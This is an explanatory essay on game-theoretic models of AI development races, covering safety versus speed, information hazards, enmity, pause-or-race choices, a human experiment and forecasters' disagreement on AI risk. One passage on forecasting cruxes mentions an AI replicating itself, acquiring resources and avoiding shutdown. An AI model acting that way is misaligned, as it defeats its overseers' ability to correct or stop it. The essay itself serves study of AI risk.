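Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.6. With a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of catastrophe. To overtake, the follower would have to choose a safety level just below 0.2, which would make winning worth just under 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, losing would be worth 0.25 to the follower and overtaking almost 0.3, so the follower would overtake.

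Other equilibria exist. A follower that expects to lose the race loses nothing by being reckless, so it could drop all precautions, and the leader would then have to lower its safety to Δ to stay ahead. When e is below 1, any leader safety level between Δ and Δ/e is an equilibrium, and Armstrong and colleagues used the highest. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) has a result that supports their choice. In its model, luck also affects who wins, so a reckless follower may win by chance and suffer the consequences of its recklessness. As luck becomes less important, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the follower's approaches (1 − e) times that amount.

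### Two worked cases

The table gives the risk of catastrophe for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3, e = 1 | 0 | 4/27 (15%) | 8/27 (30%) |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

In the race with a μ of 3 and an e of 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions, because en is 2, which is less than μ. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes full precautions when that capability is at least 2. A catastrophe is possible only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4/9 of the time. The winner's average risk in those races is 1/3, so the overall risk is 4/27. If capabilities are public, a catastrophe is possible whenever the gap between the teams is below 1, which happens 5/9 of the time. The winner's average risk in those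 races is 8/15, so the overall risk is 8/27.

In the race with a μ of 1 and an e of 0.5, en is exactly 1, so teams that know nothing again take full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability, x, never takes full precautions, because its safety is x/1.5 and x cannot exceed 1. The winner's average capability is 2/3, so average safety is 4/9 and the risk is 5/9, or 56%. If capabilities are public, the gap between the two teams, Δ, is at least 0.5 in a quarter of races, and the leader then takes full precautions. The average risk in the other three quarters is again 5/9, so the overall risk falls to 42%. This case does depend on which equilibrium the teams reach. If the leader's safety were always Δ, the risk with public capabilities would be 67%, higher than the 56% when each team knows only its own capability.

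### Why knowing more can raise the risk

A team that doesn't know its own capability is cautious, because it can't tell whether cutting its precautions would save it from defeat or endanger a victory it would have had anyway. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting them, and a team that learns a rival is close behind risks losing the race if it stays careful. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect of knowing more an information hazard.

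Public knowledge of capabilities also has a benefit, because a leader that is far ahead can see that it has time to be careful. Suppose μ is 1, e is 0.5, and the leader's capability is 0.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader runs a 47% risk whether its rival's capability is 0.6 or 0.2. If capabilities are public, the leader runs a 60% risk against a rival at 0.6 and no risk against a rival at 0.2.

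Which effect is stronger depends on how often races are close and how often the winner is weak. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is high only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak, and the chance of this falls very quickly as μ rises. When capabilities are public, a high risk requires only that the top two teams are close. If μ doubles from 3 to 6 with enmity at 1, the risk falls from 15% to 4% in the first case but only from 30% to 16% in the second. With enmity at 0.5, public knowledge is safer when μ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous when it is above.

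The number of competitors matters for the same reason. With an enmity of 0.5, a μ of 1 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With a μ of 4, adding the three teams lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because it is unlikely that all five teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the same change at a μ of 4 raises the risk from 12% to 27%, because the top two teams are more often close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge usually helps. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

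### Information about danger is different

In the model, the teams already know exactly how dangerous each safety level is. Learning who is ahead can increase the risk, but this is no reason to hide evidence about the technology's dangers. Armstrong and colleagues did not study the effect of such evidence, though their equations can be adapted to do so.

Suppose scientists discover that even full precautions leave a 20% chance of catastrophe, whichever team wins. Every team's chance of success falls by a fifth, so the new danger cancels out, as it does when r and q are equal. No team has a reason to change its safety level.

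Evidence about how much precautions achieve can instead lower the risk. Suppose two teams with a μ of 1 and an e of 1 don't know their capabilities. They believe that an AI built without precautions has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it is certain to cause one. Cutting safety therefore seems less dangerous than it is, and repeating the earlier calculation with this belief gives a safety level of 0.25. The teams think they are running a 60% risk, but the true risk is 75%. If a study corrects their mistake, they raise their safety to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%.

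The correction would help even if each team thought the other's victory worse than catastrophe. At an e of 2, it would lower the risk from 100% to 75%. Such a team still prefers a safe win to a disastrous one, and it can choose its precautions rather than only whether to go ahead or yield, so evidence about the precautions can change what it does.

### Enmity above 1

Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory but leave them out of the analysis. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls even an enmity of 1 "likely not realistic" for states, which would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. But someone who expects a rival's rule to be permanent and worse than extinction could have an enmity above 1. The figures that follow come from extending the 2013 equations to such cases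 and are not results of the original model.

When teams know nothing, or know only their own capability, the derivations also hold for e above 1, because no step requires e to be 1 or less. For two teams and a μ of 1, the risk is 1 − 1/(2e) when they know nothing and 1 − 2/(3(e + 1)) when each knows its own capability. Both risks rise towards 100% as e grows.

The public-information rule, which sets the leader's safety at Δ/e, needs a correction when enmity is above 1. Δ/e is then smaller than Δ, but the leader has no reason to go that low, because any safety level below Δ wins even if the follower drops every precaution. The leader can't go above Δ, because the follower would accept certain catastrophe rather than lose. The leader's safety is therefore Δ (or 1, if the gap is larger than 1) at every enmity from 1 upwards. The average gap between two capabilities drawn from 0 to 1 is 1/3,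 so the average risk stays at 2/3 however far enmity rises above 1.

| Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 90% | 89% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition up to an enmity of 1.5. Above that, public knowledge is the safest, and above 3, complete ignorance is the most dangerous. These thresholds depend on μ. When μ is 3, public knowledge becomes the safest at an enmity of about 2.1.

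A leader that knows the size of its lead can keep that much safety and still win, whatever its rival does. At an enmity of 1 the follower is already willing to drop every precaution, so more enmity cannot make it a stronger competitor. Teams that don't know who is ahead lack this protection. Each has to consider that a small cut in safety might decide the race, so it cuts more as its dread of losing grows.

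The advantage of openness at high enmity depends on the assumption that the follower can cause a catastrophe only by winning. At an enmity of 2, the follower would rather see the leader's project end in disaster than succeed. Outside the model, it might sabotage the project or start a war, and learning that it was too far behind to win could encourage it to do so.

### Equal and fixed enmity

Real competitors may feel very different levels of enmity. With two teams and public capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on the follower's enmity, because the leader only has to keep the follower from overtaking. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the follower has Ruth's enmity of 0.1, the leader can take full precautions. If the follower has Karl's enmity of 0.3, the leader's safety falls to 0.67 and the risk is 33%. A leader can therefore be more careful if it convinces the follower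 that the leader's victory would be harmless.

The same reasoning applies if competitors disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, because an actor that fears catastrophe less has higher enmity. Mao's calm about nuclear war is an example. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear a disaster more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

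They also give two reasons why enmity might be high. The competitors may already be hostile, or the technology may give its owner great power over everyone else. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A race to build a better fighter aircraft would involve little enmity in this sense, even between bitter enemies, because losing the race would do them little harm.

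Competitors can reduce enmity of the second kind by sharing what the winner gains, even if they still dislike each other. Bova and colleagues add a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose e is 0.5, the winner gives away half, and each team values the donated half at 80% of what it would be worth if that team kept it. Winning safely is then worth 0.9 and losing to a safe winner 0.65, which is 28% less, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. When μ is 1 and capabilities are public, the risk falls from 42% to 25%.

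Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects, shared discoveries and agreed aims as other ways to reduce enmity. They add that secrecy can make trust harder to build. If hiding capabilities raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, two teams with a μ of 1 that knew only their own capabilities would run a 67% risk, compared with 42% if they had stayed open and kept enmity at 0.5.

### Known risk and a single winner

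The teams in the model agree about how much danger each cut in precautions adds. If they disagreed, the team that thought the danger smallest would take the fewest precautions and be the most likely to win. Suppose one of two teams believes there is no danger and takes no precautions, and the other knows this. With a μ of 1 and neither team knowing its capability, the careful team's best reply is a safety level of 1/3. The careful team then wins 2 races in 9, and the overall risk is 93%.

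The careful team would respond this way at any level of enmity, because it expects a catastrophe if the other team wins. Its risk-taking comes from a technical disagreement, though an observer might mistake it for hatred of the rival. Convincing the careless team that the danger is real would do far more good than reducing either team's enmity.

The model also assumes that the race has one winner and that nothing happens afterwards. If the losers could catch up later, e would be lower, but they might then build dangerous systems too, creating further chances of catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also object to the assumption that the highest score always wins, since research involves luck. Later models relax several of these assumptions.

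### A race without agreements

The teams choose their safety levels once and cannot make binding promises. Two teams with a μ of 1 and an e of 1 that don't know their capabilities each expect a payoff of 0.25, because each has an even chance of winning and the winner succeeds half the time. If they could enforce full precautions on both sides, each would expect 0.5. Both would gain from such an agreement even though each considers the other's victory as bad as a catastrophe.

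Very high enmity removes this shared interest. When two equally matched teams both choose safety level s, the race is worth s × (1 − e/2) to each, so more safety benefits both as long as enmity, e, is below 2. At exactly 2, safety makes no difference to either team. Above 2, each would rather both were careless, because it dreads the other's safe victory more than it values its own. Equally matched teams with enmity between 1 and 2 could therefore still reach a safety agreement, even though neither would ever yield.

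An agreement also has to hold when the parties are tempted to cheat, which a model with a single round of choices cannot represent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the 2013 model among those in which competitors choose only once. Their own model has two companies that watch each other and change speed over time. In this model, hiding capabilities makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a company that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

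## Later models and a laboratory experiment on AI races

In the 2013 model of an AI race, the team with the highest score always wins, and every team can adjust its precautions by any amount. Some later models add luck, some let competitors wait until they understand the technology better, and some offer only a choice between racing and pausing. These changes affect when information makes a race safer and when fear of catastrophe is enough to make competitors stop.

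### How much a small lead matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the choices and payoffs of the 2013 model, but limited the race to two states and added luck. If one state's performance (its capability minus its safety level, s) is higher by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At an m of 1, a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time. At an m of 5 it wins 73% of the time, and at 20 it wins 98%. When m is infinite, the higher performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

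Decisiveness (m) determines how much a state gains by reducing its precautions. Suppose two states know that their capabilities are equal, and one cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity. The cut also lowers its expected value by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and a catastrophe is now more likely by ε in those cases. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = 2/(em), or full precautions if that is 1 or more. With an enmity of 0.5, both states take full precautions as long as decisiveness is 4 or less. They run a 50% risk of catastrophe when it is 8 and an 80% risk when it is 20.

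Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three conditions as the 2013 model. Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than each state knowing only its own. Public knowledge still lets a leader that is far ahead take more precautions, and still makes close rivals take fewer. But if luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little by cutting precautions, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In their main example, with a maximum capability, μ, of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge is safer only when m is above about 6. Even then it may not help much, because at these values the 2013 equations, which apply when m is infinite, give a risk of about 49% with either private or public knowledge.

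Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take, and they were spending heavily and keeping their results secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the Trinity test as a case of neglected safety, but this is a weaker example because the physicists had calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite.

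Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The American air force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness might have prevented the race. But after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance cannot explain most of the build-up.

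The model also assumes at first that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser tests dangerous systems too, each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Each state then chooses three quarters of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless conditions are so favourable that it takes full precautions anyway.

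### When a laggard gambles

A state that is behind can deploy a technology before it understands it, or wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this choice. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period each has the same fixed chance of moving up a level. They then decide whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a catastrophe. A state that knows more can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, and at the third level it wins without risking a catastrophe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and catastrophe −1, so each payoff is 1 lower than on the scale used so far.

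In a simplified case, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. The version it can build now has a 49% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 40% chance of achieving nothing, in which case the rival wins. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's win as a loss of e, the laggard's enmity, then its expected loss is e if it waits and 0.11 + 0.4e if it deploys. It therefore deploys if its enmity is above about 0.18. Karl, with an enmity of 0.3, would gamble, and Ruth, with 0.1, would wait. If the chance of winning were only 9% and the chance of achieving nothing were 80%, the laggard would gamble only at an enmity above 0.55, and Karl would wait too.

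If the laggard catches up, it can deploy equally powerful technology that it now understands better, perhaps with a 1% risk instead of 11%. A close race between bitter enemies can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, if the laggard's technology already works fairly well. When enmity is lower or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a close race is more dangerous.

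The result depends on the assumption that waiting makes a given level of power safer, whereas in the 2013 model a state could become safer only by giving up some of its chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues also assume that catastrophe is worse than losing. In the simplified calculation, a laggard with an enmity of 1 or more always gambles, however small its chance of winning. Where their model has several equilibria, they report the least dangerous one, so the danger between real states could be greater.

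### When safer technology does not lower the risk

In the same model, a safety improvement can backfire. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version, with a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of achieving nothing, or a bold version, with a chance r of catastrophe and a 5% chance of achieving nothing. If the chosen version achieves nothing, the rival wins. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's win as a loss of e, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.5e for the cautious version and r + 0.05e for the bold one. The state chooses the bold version if r is below 0.05 + 0.45e. Making the bold version safer can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe, if it brings r below that threshold but leaves it above 5%.

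At an enmity of 0.3, this limit is 18.5%. If researchers reduce the bold version's risk from 21% to 16%, the state switches to it from the cautious version, and the state's risk rises from 5% to 16%. At an enmity of 0.6, the limit is 32%, so the state already uses the bold version and the same research lowers its risk from 21% to 16%. Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the competitors are already using the most dangerous technology.

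The full model gives similar figures. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the riskiest version they can build if its accident risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% neither state deploys it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful.

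*The IAEA Solution* models a pact between competitors in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues argue in a May 2026 preprint that two self-interested states could each choose to pause work on superintelligence. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, separated by a capability gap Δ. Each state either races, which carries a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. They based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

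A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W, between 0 and 1, is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −C to both sides. The last variable, σ, is technological uncertainty, and a higher σ makes luck matter more in who wins. A state that "pauses" gives up some speed to take full precautions but can still win, so the model describes a very careful race better than a ban on development.

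Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time. The table gives a state's average payoff from pausing and from racing at three values of C, calculated from the model's equations.

| Cost of lost control (C) | If the rival pauses: pause or race | If the rival races: pause or race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 | 0.06 or 0.28 | Both race |
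| 4 | 0.50 or 0.20 | −0.31 or −0.18 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 or −0.53 | −1.04 or −1.08 | Both pause |

At a C of 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both states race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Preemption". At a C of 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, a case they call "Safe Harmony".

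At a C of 4, both states prefer the mutual pause, but each wants to pause only if the other does. This is the "Trust" outcome. At these payoffs, a state does better by pausing if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause.

The fourth outcome, "Subversion", requires a gap in capability. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2, it pauses once C is above about 1.4, regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values only the laggard races. It wins 38% of the time, so the chance of losing control is about 6%, compared with 15% when both race. Both pause above 3.6, without either having to trust the other.

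### Why the cost of catastrophe must be large relative to the loss from a rival's win

Racing brings a better chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster if one does win. Raising C makes the disaster worse without making victory any more valuable, so at some point racing is no longer worth it. But this point depends on how much a state would lose if its rival won. Measured from a safe win, the rival's victory is a loss of W and catastrophe is a loss of 1 + C, so enmity is

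e = W / (1 + C).

For equally capable states with a σ of 0.1, both race if enmity is above about 0.39, and both pause if it is below about 0.10. Between these values, they face the trust problem. If W is 1, the upper limit corresponds to a C of 1.6 and the lower limit to a C of 8.9. A higher perceived C lowers enmity and so turns a race into a pause, just as Russell's enmity fell when he came to believe that a nuclear war could end mankind.

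The more a state dreads its rival's victory, the higher C must be to deter it from racing. If both states expect permanent tyranny should the other win, and count it as a loss (W) of 5 instead of 1, the two limits for C rise to about 12 and 48. The model does not allow a W above 1, but its equations still hold. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control would be terrible and that racing carries a 15% risk of it, and still race.

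The 2013 model's enmity scale can already represent a C above 1, because an enmity of 0.1 means that catastrophe is ten times as bad as the rival's win. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless present such values as a departure from that model. Once C is converted to enmity, their model is the same as the public-information case of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness of 1/σ and only two permitted safety levels. The trust problem comes from allowing only two levels. If equally capable states could choose any safety level, each level of enmity would lead to a single result.

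The other variables also change the limits.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the C needed for a certain pause by about three quarters, because cutting precautions is then less likely to decide who wins. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers the required C.

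Roussel and colleagues think governments' perception of C is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and the new government institutes that test AI systems. This evidence shows growing concern about AI, but much of it is about how likely a disaster is rather than how bad it would be. It also does not show whether fear of a rival's victory has grown, which could cancel the effect of a higher C.

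### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

Writers on AI races disagree about which of these situations governments are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, two assumptions that might lead the United States to race. But they argue that, under the same assumptions, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a weakening of liberal democracy. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer mutual restraint.

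In Roussel and colleagues' model, either side could be right, depending on the cost C. When W is 1 and capabilities are equal, the prisoner's dilemma ends once C reaches about 1.6. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that the true cost is higher than that.

In December 2025, RAND presented a broader model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. Their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also examines competing states that choose how to pursue AGI. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model can produce both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Payoffs depend on the returns that states earn from their investment before anyone reaches AGI, and on their beliefs about the costs and about when AGI will arrive. States that face the same danger can therefore choose different strategies if they disagree about when AGI will arrive or expect different returns before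 then.

Income from AI products sold before AGI could strongly affect whether states race. Suppose that a racing state in the model of Roussel and colleagues also gains 0.1 from these sales. With equal capabilities, a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, both states then race up to a C of 2.4 instead of 1.6, and a pause becomes certain only at a C of 12.5 instead of 8.9. A government could fear superintelligence enough to give up winning the race, but not enough to give up the income from earlier systems.

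*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, describes another series of games. The last version adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Companies that would stop if their rivals stopped

Economists have built similar models of companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm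 than good, because each is better off winning than letting a rival win. All would be better off if none reached AGI.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that choose when to stop advancing a technology that endangers everyone. They earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rivals' does. When the danger is high relative to profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If the companies can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will stop first. Better evidence of the danger would make every company more eager for a general halt, but it would not show whether the others had stopped.

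### An AI race played online

In models of this kind, competitors calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people they recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished the experiment. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

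Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

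A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and expected an earlier test of people's taste for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe almost equally often.

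The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. The regression estimates and the signs of the test statistics indicate that this group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, although one figure caption reports the opposite. The difference was small to moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation. The comparison is also weaker evidence than one planned in advance, because the 10% group took part later.

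The rules may explain why a higher maximum had so little effect. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe earns 9 points and half the prize, or 59 in total. A player who chooses Unsafe just once earns 10.4 points and the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player averages about 99 points.

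The other findings came from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns without a hypothesis fixed in advance. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and had an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent. But this pattern may arise because both players in some pairs were more reckless than those in others. Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned regression, which allows for such differences, gave an estimate less than half as large that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

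The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, and in a simpler analysis of all the decisions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Falling behind may therefore have made some people more reckless, but the data don't show that it generally does.

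The experiment also differs from a contest between states. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so there was no shared catastrophe. Losers missed a prize but did not have to live under the winner's rule. The players were individuals making quick decisions, 44% of them from South Africa, whereas governments have advisers, spies and months to negotiate. The game can show that some people respond more to a rival's conduct than to a stated risk, even when they have no quarrel with the rival, but it cannot show how large this effect would be in a government or whether fear of extinction would outweigh it.

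### Three kinds of information

Information about who is ahead can make a race safer or more dangerous, even if no one's opinion of the technology changes. It tends to make the race safer when luck matters or the gap is large, and more dangerous when the race is close and a small lead is decisive. Even a clear gap can be dangerous if the competitor who is behind can gamble on technology it does not yet understand.

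Information about how dangerous the technology is changes nothing if the danger is the same whoever wins and whatever they do, but it can change a great deal if the danger comes from cutting corners. Suppose equally capable states in the model of Roussel and colleagues have a W of 1, a σ of 0.1 and a C of 4, which leaves them with the trust problem. If they learn that racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15% for the same gain in speed, both pause regardless of what they expect the other to do, even though their view of how bad the rival's victory would be has not changed. Good news can have the opposite effect, as when a state responds to a safer design by deploying a more powerful one.

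The models usually assume that each side already knows how much the other fears its victory, so they provide the least insight into the effects of this kind of information. Suppose two equally capable states both have a C of 4, but each believes that the other has a C of 1 and is certain to race. Both then race, and each gets −0.18 instead of the 0.50 it would have had if both had paused. Learning the truth would make a mutual pause possible. But if the rival's C really is 1, a state that had planned to pause will race once it learns this, which raises the risk of losing control from 12% to 15%.

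Each side also has a reason to mislead the other. A leader in a nuclear crisis gains by seeming unafraid of catastrophe, but a government in a trust problem gains by seeming to fear it, because its rival will pause only if it expects the government to pause too. A government that secretly intends to race would also claim to fear catastrophe, since racing is worth 0.57 to it if its rival pauses and only 0.28 if its rival races. Its rival therefore learns little from such claims. Accepting inspections that would detect racing is better evidence, because a government that meant to race would be less willing to accept them.

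## Forecasters who shared their evidence on AI risk and still disagreed

Most race models assume that competitors agree on how dangerous the technology is. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out why well-informed people disagree about the danger of AI. It paid 22 people with sharply different views on the question to argue with each other for eight weeks, and their forecasts barely changed.

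### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the institute had held a larger tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) forecast threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not spent long enough on the arguments.

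Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe how the institute tested this suspicion. They chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The institute found the concerned participants partly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

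The sceptics read the case for concern and could question AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

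| Group | Median risk by 2100, before | Median risk by 2100, after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Every sceptic ended with a lower figure than every concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

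The institute picked these people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already been through one tournament without changing their minds. The result may exaggerate how stubborn forecasters are in general. Still, beliefs often shift little in such projects, which researchers call adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

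### The questions most likely to change their minds

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and might change a forecast about 2100. A good crux has a reasonably likely answer that would change someone's mind. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, fall to 15.7%. By the study's standards, this would be one of the more informative questions for her.

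One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Such a finding would have raised the median sceptic's forecast of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

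This is partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The institute also didn't ask how forecasters would respond to several surprising answers at once, so everything they learn by 2030 could close more of the gap than the answer to any single question.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halved population or widespread misery, the sceptics put the risk at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed mainly over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.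 The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

These disagreements are not about how bad a catastrophe would be. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also found that the two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals. But both studies looked at disputes about what AI will do, which tend to involve disagreements about cause and effect. Asking people whether to race a hostile government might reveal differences in values that neither study was designed to find.

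### How the forecasts have fared

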